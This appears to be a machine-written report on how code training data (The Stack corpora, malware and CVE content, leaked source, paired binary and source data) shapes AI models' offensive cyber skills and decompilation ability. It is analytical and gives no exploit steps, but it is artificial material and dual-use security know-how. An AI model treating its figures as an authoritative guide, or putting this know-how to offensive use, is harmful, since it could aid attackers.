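# How the composition of code training data shapes AI offensive cyber capability

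## Code as training data, and what counts as offensive cyber capability

A large language model learns to continue text, and what it can do depends heavily on the text its developers train it on. A good part of that text is source code. Models trained on enough code can write, repair and explain software. Some can also find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker into a system, and build exploits for them. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden, such as control of the machine.

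Developers train models on a mix of ordinary code, some compiled code, security writing, hacking exercises and automatically marked practice tasks. If offensive skill comes from a few specialised sources, a developer could leave them out, but this will achieve little if the skill comes with general programming ability. The same program can also take several forms, so the training data varies more than the word "code" suggests.

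### One function in four forms

Here is a harmless function, in the language C, that splits a restaurant bill:

```c
// split the bill equally
int share(int food, int drink, int guests) {
    int total = food + drink;
    return total / guests;
}
```

The type `int` marks a value as a whole number. The names show a human reader what the numbers stand for, and the first line is a comment, written only for people. A processor can't run this code until a compiler has translated it.

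Many compilers begin by turning the source into an intermediate representation, a simplified form that is easier to analyse and rearrange. In LLVM, a widely used family of compiler components, the function looks roughly like this:

```
define i32 @share(i32 %food, i32 %drink, i32 %guests) {
  %add = add nsw i32 %food, %drink
  %div = sdiv i32 %add, %guests
  ret i32 %div
}
```

`i32` is a 32-bit integer, `sdiv` divides signed numbers, and `nsw` lets the compiler assume that the sum fits in 32 bits. The comment is gone, and so is the variable `total`, which is now just the result of an addition.

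Next, the compiler chooses instructions for a particular processor. The table shows them for x86-64, the design used in most PCs and servers. The left column is assembly, a readable line-by-line notation, and the middle column is machine code, the numbers the processor executes.

| Assembly | Machine code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `movl %edx, %ecx` | 89 d1 | moves `guests` out of the way, because division needs the place it was in |
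| `leal (%rdi,%rsi), %eax` | 8d 04 37 | adds `food` and `drink` |
| `cltd` | 99 | prepares the sum for a signed division |
| `idivl %ecx` | f7 f9 | divides the sum by `guests` |
| `ret` | c3 | returns to whatever called the function |

The whole function is nine bytes long. The bytes are taken from the LLVM Project Blog's *Life of an instruction in LLVM* (2012), which traces the same calculation through the compiler. In that article, the function is called `foo`, its inputs are `aa`, `bb` and `cc`, and the code has no comment or reference to a restaurant. The bytes are the same because they don't depend on the names.

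A practised reader can still recover some information from the nine bytes. Harvard CS 61's course notes *Assembly* explain that on Linux, a function's first three inputs arrive in fixed registers (small storage slots inside the processor) and its result leaves in another. The reader can therefore tell that the function takes three signed numbers and returns one, but not that the numbers had to do with a dinner.

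Larger programs lose more when they are compiled. Loops and conditions turn into jumps. Assembly printed by a compiler still labels the jump targets, but disassembly, which is assembly recovered from a finished program, gives only their addresses. The named fields of a data structure become fixed distances in memory (*Behavioral Containment*, 2026). An optimising compiler also copies small functions into the functions that call them, merges duplicates and deletes code that can never run. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) compiled 15 small C programs at four levels of optimisation, which left 220 functions to evaluate at the lowest level and 132 at the highest.

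The resulting file of machine code and data is called a binary. It can include the original function names and line numbers for debugging, but software companies usually remove these before they ship a product, which leaves a stripped binary.

Compilation can't be cleanly reversed, because many different source programs produce the same binary. The bill function would compile to the same code if its author had skipped `total` and written the sum and the division on one line. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the compiler reduces several very different functions for adding two numbers, including one with a loop and one that calls itself, to the same single instruction. It is impossible to tell from that instruction which version he wrote. The same source also compiles to different machine code on different processors, so a model trained on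 plenty of x86 code may not have been trained on much that resembles the code in a phone.

Decompilation is the attempt to go back regardless, from a binary to readable source code that behaves the same way. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, went through 405 studies of it and stress that the result is generally a reconstruction and not the unique original. Conventional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays work by fixed rules, and their output goes by the name of pseudo-C. For a stripped copy of the bill function it would be something like this:

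```c
int FUN_00101130(int param_1, int param_2, int param_3) {
    return (param_1 + param_2) / param_3;
}
```

Decompiler output is rarely much better than that. According to *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026), pseudo-C from real software is full of placeholder types such as `undefined4`, raw memory offsets and `goto` jumps. Language models can supply likely names and tidier structure, but they may also change what the program does without the change being obvious. As training data, source code and machine code are therefore nearly different languages, and skill with one need not carry over to the other.

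### What a model trains on, and when

Developers train a model in stages and use different data in each. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all of the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, scientific papers, code and similar material. In this stage, the model only learns to predict the next token. A mid-training stage follows on 100 billion selected tokens, with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and then a short stage on long documents. In post-training, the last stage, the model learns by imitating good answers, by comparing better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts an exercise many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

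Mid-training is the vaguest of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data than the former and more data than the latter. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as strengthening chosen abilities, such as coding, without losing general ones. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, while the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports trillions for a model that specialises in programming.

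Those trillions include code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, the main public host for software projects. About 600 billion tokens are whole repositories, with each project's files kept together. The team also collected web pages, had another model rewrite them as clean text, and added synthetic text, which a model wrote for the purpose. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives exact proportions for a mid-training mixture at NVIDIA. About 41 percent is proposed code changes and the discussion around them, and 20 percent is repositories. Another 20 percent repeats pretraining data so that the model doesn't lose what it had learned. Agent traces, which are records of a model working through a task with tools, make up 10 percent, and the rest is edit histories, build logs and long documents.

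Reinforcement learning needs exercises that a computer can grade. The Qwen Team made about 800,000 by planting bugs in working projects. It kept a bug only if the project's own tests failed with the bug in place and passed again once it was removed. None of these exercises is labeled as security data, but finding a mistake in a large, unfamiliar codebase is much of a vulnerability researcher's work. This overlap makes it hard to tell which training data causes a model's offensive capability.

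### Three offensive tasks

*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a classification by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security skills, covers a wide range of skills, including scouting a target, writing malware, tricking employees and staying hidden afterwards. It also distinguishes knowledge from capability. For example, a model may be able to define every kind of memory error and still fail to find one. Research on training data covers only part of this range, and most of that research concerns three tasks.

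Recovering source code from binaries is one skill that both attackers and defenders want, because they often lack the source. Most commercial software ships without it, as does the firmware in routers and cameras that attackers target. Much malware reaches analysts only as a binary, and they have to work out what it does. Companies also audit software they have bought and maintain old programs whose source has been lost. *Behavioral Containment* covers another defensive use, checking whether a shipped binary still contains a publicly known flaw.

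Of the three, finding vulnerabilities is the most evenly shared between defenders and attackers. Both look for the same mistakes, often by the same methods, and differ in whether they then fix the mistakes or exploit them. The search can start from source code or from a binary, and the two starting points may draw on quite different training data.

Building exploits is the most offensive of these skills, because attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can often patch a flaw without one. It involves turning a known flaw into a working attack, often despite the operating system's protections. Defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw is real, decide which reported bugs to fix first, and check that a fix works.

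A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 comes close to the company's strongest model, Mythos 5, at spotting vulnerabilities but remains well behind it at turning them into working exploits. A model's ranking on one task is therefore weak evidence of its ranking on the others. Cyber skill is also hard to separate from ordinary coding skill. Irregular acknowledges that the two probably go together in AI systems and sees no good way to draw a clear line between them.

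Koller and Schmidt cite Anthropic's November 2025 account of a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations in which an AI agent did most of the work. Because the same skills are useful to both attackers and defenders, developers have tended to restrict access to them rather than build models without them. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model in two forms, and the form for general use has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology.

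### When does a data source cause a skill?

Uplift usually means the increase in what an attacker can do with a model's help. The word works for data as well: how much more can the model do because of a given source? A source drives uplift if a model trained without it, and otherwise alike, would do worse. In symbols, let S(D) be the average score, on some offensive task, of models trained on a mixture D. Let D′ be a mixture that has an equal amount of neutral text in place of the source. Then

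uplift from the source = S(D) − S(D′)

and the source is a driver if the difference is above zero. The neutral text matters because without it the second model would also have had less training. The average matters because two runs on identical data can come out a little different.

Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a comparison of this kind on ordinary programming. They mid-trained two copies of a model on 100 billion tokens each, one with agent traces in the mixture and one without, then gave both identical further training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports to fix, the version with traces solved 63.5 percent, the version without them 60.5 percent, and a model with no mid-training 59.7 percent. Only the 3.0-point gap between the two mid-trained versions can be attributed to the traces, because the gap to the third model also reflects 100 billion extra tokens of training.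 On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks and gives noisier results, the version without traces scored 18.5, below the 22.9 of the model with no mid-training. A claim that a model would do worse without certain data therefore has to specify the task.

This definition can miss a source's contribution when sources overlap. Suppose contest write-ups and textbooks both contain the same hacking technique. A model trained without one would still learn the technique from the other, so each source looks harmless when tested alone, even though a model trained without both would lack the skill. An ablation, which is an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient, can therefore miss a real cause. Ablations can also mislead when the model is tested too early. Singhal and colleagues found that quick measurements before post-training didn't reliably predict how their models would perform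 after it.

Hardly anybody can run the ideal experiment on a leading model, since it would mean paying to train the model twice, so the available evidence is less direct. Inspecting a corpus shows only what a model could have learned from it. Training experiments, in which researchers add machine code or security texts and measure the change, come closer to showing cause, but they mostly use small models and don't always include a matched control. Tests of finished models measure their skill without identifying its source. Developers know what went into their own models and can compare those with and without cyber training, though the models tend to differ in other ways too. Developers also offer explanations. For example, Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities", which is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result. Experiments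 that remove data fit the definition best, but they are also mostly done at small scale.

Model size is the most common confounder in judging the effect of training data. A newer model may have had more security data than its predecessor, but it is often also larger and trained with more computing power, either of which could explain a better score. The effort allowed during the test also affects the score. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three general-purpose models, given no extra training, could recover source code from binaries. Larger models did better, and letting models compile their attempts and try again after seeing the errors improved results without any new training data.

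A model's tools can also affect its score. A model that acts as an agent works through a scaffold, the software that passes it files and runs its commands. The Qwen Team found that training in one scaffold transferred only weakly to others, so a poor score may reflect an unfamiliar scaffold more than a missing skill.

Scores sometimes change because the set of test items has changed. Koller and Schmidt asked seven models to name functions from decompiled code. Average scores fell as compiler optimisation increased, mostly because optimisation had also removed many of the functions. When they compared each surviving function only with itself across optimisation levels, the decline almost disappeared.

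The last confound is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases where it made meaningless rewards in reinforcement learning look as effective as correct ones. Outsiders can rule out contamination only if they can search the training data. Most developers don't publish that data, including many that release their models for download.

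## What code corpora are known to contain

Few developers publish their training data, so nearly all the hard evidence about what code corpora contain comes from a few open collections. Most of it concerns The Stack family. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls the second version of The Stack the current industry standard.

### How The Stack was put together

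BigCode, an open collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built The Stack v2 to train its StarCoder2 models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team started from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, and took the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch as of September 2023. The metadata gave no licence for 96.93 percent of repositories, so the team used a scanner to search their files for licence texts. It kept permissively licensed files and files with no licence, and left out commercially licensed code and copyleft code, whose licence requires derived works to stay open.

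The next filters removed files generated by other programs, files with very long lines, files in which less than a quarter of the characters were letters, and files with long runs of encoded data, such as hexadecimal numbers. They were meant to remove useless text, but the last one also removes any source file into which someone has pasted a long enough binary as numbers. After filtering, the data for the largest model, StarCoder2-15B, included 775 billion tokens of source code in 619 languages. Pull requests (proposed code changes, with the discussion around them), bug reports, notebooks, documentation and other text brought the total to 913 billion.

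Very little of this is low-level code. Assembly makes up 7.74 of the 1,922.82 gigabytes (0.4 percent) that Lozhkov and colleagues report for 32 popular languages. C and C++ together take up about 42 times as much space. Programmers chose to include this assembly in their projects, and it presumably often has the comments and meaningful labels that disassembly lacks.

Intermediate representation accounts for another 6 billion tokens, or 0.7 percent. To make it, the team compiled about four million solutions to programming problems, in 11 languages, and paired each result with its source. Half the pairs go from source code to intermediate representation and half go the other way, so StarCoder2 incidentally got a little practice at something close to decompilation. The team included the pairs because it hoped a shared representation would help the model with rare programming languages.

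In 2026 Hugging Face released *The Stack v3*, a much larger successor. It lists 43.9 billion files from 224 million repositories but includes the contents of only 15.6 billion. The crawler never saved the contents of 13.5 billion because they were binaries, files over 5 megabytes, or shortcuts and other irregular files. The software couldn't recognise a programming language in the remaining 14.8 billion. Compiled programs therefore appear in the list of files but not in the text a model would train on.

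| | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Software Heritage archive, September 2023 | direct crawl of GitHub, August 2025 |
| Source code in the training version | 775 billion tokens, 619 languages | about 4.9 trillion tokens, 713 languages |
| Licences | permissive or none | permissive or none |
| Pull requests and bug reports | in the StarCoder2 training data | none |
| Malware scan | yes, with 59,442 files removed | none listed |
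| Keys and passwords | placeholders where a detector found them | the same in the training version, but left in the full version |

Some of the growth comes from correcting an error. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the Hugging Face team discovered that a bug in deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, had discarded more files from The Stack v2 than intended.

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, made a separate crawl, starting with 192 million GitHub repositories and keeping 3.98 billion files after screening, cleaning and deduplication. They then selected about 400 billion tokens of code that solves some computational problem, and used a model to turn part of it into about 150 billion tokens of exercises. With 10 billion tokens of further training in each case, a small model scored 7.8 percentage points higher on EvalPlus, a set of programming problems,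 when its code came from the selected part rather than the broader pool. Replacing half of the selected code with exercises added another 8.4 points. None of this work concerned security, but it shows that the choice of code can change a skill considerably while the amount of training stays the same.

Many other collections draw on The Stack. *Common Corpus* (2025) contains 283 billion tokens of permissively licensed code from The Stack v1 and v2, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) takes only the openly licensed code from v2. An audit of The Stack v2 is therefore informative about many models besides StarCoder2.

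### Public code that never reaches a corpus

Exploits, malware and leaked programs are all online somewhere, but models have not necessarily trained on them. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examined much less harmful material, a collection of 16,899 small Java bugs and their fixes from open-source projects. It checked whether The Stack v2 contained the faulty version, the corrected one, or both, and found neither in 67 percent of cases.

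The check has weaknesses. The researchers searched a compact index of sampled snippets rather than the data itself, and they padded short bugs with surrounding code, so an edit to a neighbouring line could hide a match. Many of the files had probably also changed by 2023, and The Stack v2 keeps only the latest version. Still, most of the bugs were missing, even though they came from public projects prominent enough to be included in a research benchmark. This is a reason to be more skeptical of claims that material must be in the training data because it was on the internet.

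### Exploit code and malware

Published exploit code is the category with the least evidence. Security researchers often post working exploits, so The Stack almost certainly contains some, but no published audit seems to count them. Existing inventories sort files by language or general function, so they don't separate exploits from other code. In Tu et al.'s inventory, for example, every file has one of seven roles, such as algorithm, web service, tool or test, and none relates to security. Exploits also appear in articles and advisories, which reach a model through web text and wouldn't show up in an inventory of code.

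Some figures exist for malware. *The Stack* (2022) lists developing a method for removing malicious code as future work, so the dataset's first version came out without one. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that a scanner flagged 654 files as unsafe and that the team removed them before releasing version 1.2. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues ran the antivirus program ClamAV over the code, pull requests, notebooks and bug reports. It flagged 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009 percent, and the team deleted them.

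The flagged files do not show how much malware GitHub contains, or prove that the rest is clean. Antivirus programs mostly recognise malicious files already in circulation, and malware's source code may look nothing like the compiled file that infects a computer. The scan also left out signatures with a high risk of false alarms, so it probably missed some malicious files. Some of the flagged files may have been harmless, such as a tutorial that quotes a malicious script.

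The Stack v3 may be worse in this respect. Hugging Face describes its processing in detail but lists no malware scan. It warns that the data may contain malicious code and that people could use models trained on it to generate malware. Nobody seems to have measured how much malicious code the dataset contains.

### Security fixes

Auditors have examined old vulnerabilities much more closely. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, a research archive of the version history of nearly all public projects. They checked whether each file in the corpus had a later version, and whether the programmer who made the change had mentioned a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. In the smaller, cleaner edition of the corpus, 19,944 of the 87 million files had a later version that fixes a known vulnerability, and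 the changes mentioned 6,947 different CVEs. Half of all updates they found, security-related or not, dated from June 2020 or earlier, so the corrected code had typically been available for years when BigCode assembled the corpus.

These figures are approximate because a change that mentions a CVE may also touch files that were never vulnerable, and many programmers fix flaws without citing a CVE number. The count for the larger edition, which has 583 million files, is even less reliable because it is based on a sample of one in 128 changes. The same sampling applied to the smaller edition would give an estimate of about 97,000 affected files, nearly five times the complete count. A few changes that each touched a great many files probably distort the sample.

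This audit establishes that models train on vulnerable code. Training on the history of a fix is different, because it includes both the flawed version and the corrected one. The main part of The Stack v2 has no such histories, since it takes a single snapshot of each repository. The dataset's pull requests do provide them, showing the lines before and after a change along with the reviewers' comments. Lozhkov and colleagues started with about 300 million pull requests and kept some 3.3 million, totaling 19.5 billion tokens. They dropped any whose title mentioned dependencies, which must have removed many routine replacements of a vulnerable library. It is unknown how many of the remaining pull requests repair a security flaw.

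The Stack v3 has neither pull requests nor version history, so developers who want records of fixes have to collect them separately. Some do, and proposed changes and their discussion were the largest component of the NVIDIA mixture that Singhal and colleagues described.

It is doubtful that vulnerable code without its fix teaches a model to attack anything. A model that sees an unmarked flaw may instead learn to write the same flaw. Jahanshahi and Mockus raise this concern, but acknowledge that nobody had directly confirmed the link between flaws in the training data and flaws in the output. Al-Kaswan and colleagues later found some support for it using Java bugs. Models reproduced the faulty line far more often than the fix, especially when the faulty version was in the corpus.

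### Exposed credentials

Programmers regularly leave passwords and access keys in their code by mistake. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. He found 11,908 credentials that still worked when his software tried them, spread over 2.76 million of the archive's 2.67 billion pages. One key appeared 57,029 times.

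The title overstates what the scan could show. Leon, who works for a company that makes scanning software, examined a source that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses, not DeepSeek's own filtered corpus. He acknowledges that he could not access proprietary datasets. But he did audit data that developers train on, and no such audit exists for exploits.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a much larger count for GitHub, from the security company GitGuardian, which detected 23.8 million credentials in changes published there during 2024. GitGuardian also found at least one credential in 4.61 percent of the 69.6 million repositories it scanned. These figures describe what was online, and a training corpus can contain fewer credentials. A corpus built from the latest version of each repository would miss any key that its owner had since deleted, and the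 training versions of The Stack replace the keys and passwords that their detector finds. The full edition of The Stack v3 doesn't replace them, and Hugging Face tells users to do so themselves.

Passwords and keys in training data matter less for offensive skill than one might expect from how many there are. A model that has memorised a working password creates a privacy problem for the owner, who can fix it by changing the password, but the model hasn't learned to find a vulnerability. At most, seeing thousands of misplaced keys might teach it where programmers tend to leave them.

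### Leaked software

Some source code became public against its owner's will. Parts of the Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 source code leaked in February 2004, and Windows XP source code leaked in September 2020. A large part of the code for the streaming service Twitch leaked in October 2021. Attack tools have leaked as well. In 2015 intruders published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry worm used one of the leaked exploits within weeks.

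No known audit has looked for any of this in a training corpus. The closest evidence concerns ordinary code that has lost its licence. Jahanshahi and Mockus compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, a collection of public projects, and found 90.3 million files in the corpus that occurred in more than one project. For about two thirds of them, the project that the corpus named as the origin wasn't where the file had first appeared. About 2.9 million came from projects with restrictive licences, although the corpus listed them as permissive or unlicensed. Licence information evidently gets lost when people copy code, and a licence filter could miss a copied piece of leaked software in the same way. But the comparison can't detect a program whose original was never public, and it doesn't show that the corpus contains leaked code.

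If any leaked source code did enter a training corpus, it could plausibly help an attacker. Leaked source supplies the names, comments and structure that a closed product's binary lacks. Companies also carry old code forward into new versions, so a model trained on the source of one release might help analyze the binary of a later one. A leaked attack tool is useful as a worked example of professional quality.

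The reasons for doubt seem stronger for most of this material. A leak of fifty million lines, at roughly ten tokens a line, is 500 million tokens, or about 0.01% of The Stack v3. Deduplication would reduce many copies to one or a few. Much of the material is also old, and the products have changed since. Openly available code already has plenty of examples of how an operating system manages memory and how such code goes wrong. The training set of StarCoder2-15B alone has 326 gigabytes of C and C++. Security analysts have also publicly taken apart the famous attack tools, so ordinary articles describe the techniques.

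Leaked software probably adds little to a model's overall ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, because there is relatively little of it and open alternatives exist. It might help against the specific program that leaked, since the leak may be the only source of information about that program. This is a judgement from the circumstances, as no known study measures the effect.

### What developers disclose

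Lozhkov and colleagues complained in 2024 that OpenAI and Google gave no development details for GPT-4 and Gemini, and that the makers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder released their models without the training data. Little had improved by October 2025, when Al-Kaswan and colleagues reviewed the 50 best models on EvalPlus and found that only two, both variants of StarCoder2, had open training data.

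A few developers partly disclose what their corpora contain. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, describes a pretraining corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens. Its code includes permissively licensed files from public repositories, web pages that contain code, and synthetic material such as code reviews, rewritten programs and translations between programming languages. A good deal of this code never existed on GitHub in that form, which limits what an audit of GitHub could reveal about the model.

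Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic says it removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers. Its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and doesn't access pages that require a password. The description of the data omits the share of code, the programming languages, the names of the datasets, and whether the mix included binaries, disassembly, exploits or malware. The crawler's rules make it less likely that Anthropic itself gathered stolen code from closed forums, but they don't cover the datasets it got from others.

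The system card's one definite statement on security is that Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks. But a broad web crawl can still bring in exploits and security articles that nobody selected, and a model would learn from those too.

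## Decompilation models trained on paired machine code and source

Public code corpora contain hardly any compiled programs, so researchers who want a model to read binaries make the training data themselves. They compile open-source code and pair each function's machine code with its source. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to translate machine code back into source. Enough groups have now tried this that we can examine how much the pairs contribute and whether a general model could decompile programs without them.

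### Decompilation as translation

A translation model takes a text x, here the assembly or pseudo-C of one function, and assigns a probability to any possible source text y. It builds up this probability one token at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Training adjusts the model on many pairs of machine code and source code, and each adjustment makes the real source code a little more probable given the machine code. The trained model then writes a function by repeatedly choosing a likely next token.

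Probabilities suit the problem because it has no unique answer. For the bill-splitting function, a trained model would give the `/` a very high probability but would have to guess a name for the number of guests. It would probably output one that programmers often give to a divisor, such as `n` or `count`.

This kind of training rewards text that resembles the original, even though a single token can change what a program does. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that fills a list with numbers that go up by two. For the input 3, the original produces 3, 5 and 7. A model's translation was readable and compiled without errors, but it produced 3, 7 and 9 because it used `(i + 1) * 2` instead of `i * 2`.

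*A Neural-based Program Decompiler* (2019) set the goal of recovering source that compiles to the same low-level code as the original. Most later work uses a weaker condition, also found in that paper, that the recovered program must give the right outputs for a set of test inputs.

### Cheap pairs and their biases

The pairs are easy to produce because a compiler generates the machine code from known source, so nobody has to work out what a binary does. One function can yield many pairs. Kohli and colleagues turned 500 functions into 45,000 test binaries by compiling each for nine processor designs at five levels of optimisation, with and without the original names. Debugging information can also link individual source lines to instructions. In *ASAP*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat these links as approximate because optimisation rearranges the code.

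Getting whole projects to build with all their libraries is probably the harder part. *Decompile-Bench* (2025) lists two earlier collections of complete functions from real projects, with 60,000 and 154,000 pairs, and mentions large private collections at commercial companies. Its own public collection has two million pairs from permissively licensed C and C++ projects.

Most of this work covers only one language and one type of processor. Of the 18 methods that Kohli and colleagues reviewed, 14 handle only C and 13 handle only x86-64. The functions also tend to be simple. In the dataset that Liu and colleagues used, about 95 percent have no more than ten basic blocks, which are stretches of code without a jump in the middle. The pairs also may not resemble the binaries that security analysts care about most, because all the source is open and few open-source projects deliberately scramble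 their code, as malware authors often do.

### Compiling, behaving and reading well

Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures of success in 22 papers. Most of these measures assess whether the recovered code compiles, whether it behaves like the original, or whether a person can read it.

Compiling is the easiest of these to achieve and is weak evidence of the other two. In *Constraint-Guided Multi-Agent Decompilation for Executable Binary Recovery*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the conventional decompiler RetDec on 157 binaries. Its output compiled in 98.7 percent of cases but behaved correctly in only 25.5 percent. RetDec had turned the various number types into 64-bit integers, which a compiler will accept even where they are wrong. Kohli and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter version of the measure that also requires the function to have the right interface,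 meaning that its inputs and result fit the code that calls it.

Researchers measure behaviour by running the recovered function on test inputs and comparing its outputs with the original's, a measure usually called re-executability. It is the most useful of the common measures, but a function can pass every test and still be wrong. *Revisiting Re-executability* (Hu, Wang and Leach, 2026) describes a function that checks whether a request fits inside a buffer. The recovered version adds the request's position and length as 32-bit numbers, so a sum too large for 32 bits wraps around to a small number and passes the check. None of the supplied tests caught this. An analyst who trusted the recovered code would see a security hole that the real program doesn't have.

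To find such cases, Hu and colleagues used symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that make two programs behave differently. Of the candidates that had passed all ten tests, 4.5 percent behaved differently from the original. This is probably an undercount, because many comparisons timed out.

The strictest measure recompiles the recovered source and compares the result with the original machine code byte for byte. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes projects that aim for this match and notes that it gives coding agents an unusually clear check. But the measure also rejects much correct code, because functions with the same behaviour can compile to different instructions.

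Readability often conflicts with other measures of decompilation quality. Better names don't change how the code behaves, and repairs that make it compile tend to add clutter. A system can therefore rank first on one measure and near the bottom on another.

### From single translations to repair loops

LLM4Decompile (2024) is the usual baseline for comparisons. It trained one version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for programming, to translate assembly into source code and another to clean up pseudo-C from Ghidra. Nova (2025) started from the same model but adapted it further to assembly, partly through a training objective that gives the same function similar internal representations in source code and in assembly.

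Nova and the version of LLM4Decompile that reads assembly both perform poorly on code for an unfamiliar processor. In tests by Kohli and colleagues, each recovered working code from x86-64 assembly for about a fifth of the functions. On 32-bit x86, the older form of the same processor design, Nova's rate was 1 percent and LLM4Decompile's was almost zero. The version of LLM4Decompile that reads pseudo-C scored 32 percent on x86-64 and 33 percent on 32-bit x86, because Ghidra's rules had already converted the machine code for both processors into pseudo-C.

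Loops cause much of the difficulty in decompiling assembly. In *ALT4Decompile*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined LLM4Decompile's failures by hand. Excluding cases where the input lacked necessary data, they traced more than 80 percent of the failures to complicated jumps produced by loops. In one example, the model turned three nested loops into two and merged two separate variables. They then trained a model further on assembly with the instructions grouped by loop, and gave it input in the same form. After automatic repairs to the output, 58.7 percent of its functions passed all their tests on a common benchmark, 8.9 percentage points more than the best earlier system. The form of the paired data evidently matters as well as the amount.

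Data structures are another difficulty, because the source code may define them in a different file from the function that uses them. *Idioms* (Dramko and Le Goues, 2025) trained models to write a function together with the definitions of the types it uses. It introduced a new dataset for this, because the types in earlier ones were unrealistically simple.

*SK2Decompile* (2025) splits decompilation between two models. The first recovers the structure of the code with placeholder names, and the second replaces them with better ones. For one memory allocation function, the output used `available` and `state` where the programmer had written `free` and `alloc`. These names don't match the original source, but they still work well for a reader.

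Models that work from pseudo-C tend to keep the decompiler's mistakes. If the decompiler wrongly treats a signed number as unsigned, the cleaned-up code will look fine but fail on negative inputs. Zhuang and colleagues trained a model on pseudo-C together with a compressed representation of the assembly, so that it could check one against the other. It had to learn to do this, because models otherwise attend mostly to the pseudo-C. On two sets of short programming problems, 71.9 percent of the model's functions passed their tests, compared with 64.7 percent for the strongest earlier system.

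All of these models essentially answer once, but most of the newest systems check an answer and try again. Agent4Decompile, by Zhang and colleagues, does this without any special training. It uses DeepSeek V3.2, a general-purpose model, to repair a conventional decompiler's output. A script then checks whether the result parses, compiles and produces the right outputs, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt.

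On the 157 binaries, Ghidra's unmodified output behaved correctly in 22.3 percent of cases. One attempt by DeepSeek raised this to 35.2 percent, and Agent4Decompile reached 50.3 percent. LLM4Decompile scored 12.1 percent, below Ghidra's unmodified output. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on isolated functions. When they gave it Ghidra's full output, including all the helper functions a compiler adds, it often ignored the function it was meant to translate.

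Agent4Decompile's score is somewhat inflated because the system gets feedback from the same tests used to score it. But most of the improvement doesn't depend on those tests, since the system still reached 41.6 percent with feedback only from the parser and the compiler.

Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained AutoDecompiler on pairs of machine code and source, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to correct its output using error messages and failed tests, with up to three attempts per function. The table gives the percentage of functions that passed their tests, averaged over two sets of short programming problems. AutoDecompiler and the earlier specialised models have 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

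| Input | AutoDecompiler | Best earlier specialised model | General model | General model as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 72.9 | 58.2 (CIM) | 57.9 (GPT-5.6) | 59.1 (Codex) |
| Pseudo-C | 79.5 | 64.3 (SK2Decompile) | 66.3 (DeepSeek-V4) | 77.3 (DeepSeek Harness) |

The rows use different general models, so comparing them can't show how much either model would gain from pseudo-C. Within each row, a small model trained on paired data performs comparably to a much larger general model.

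### Kohli and colleagues' comparison

In most papers, researchers test their own system on functions they chose, which makes the scores hard to compare. SK2Decompile passed 64.3 percent of the tests by Liu and colleagues, who used short problems and the same decompiler used in its training. Zhang and colleagues report only 21.0 percent under the same name, but they prompted DeepSeek to imitate SK2Decompile's two steps instead of running the trained model.

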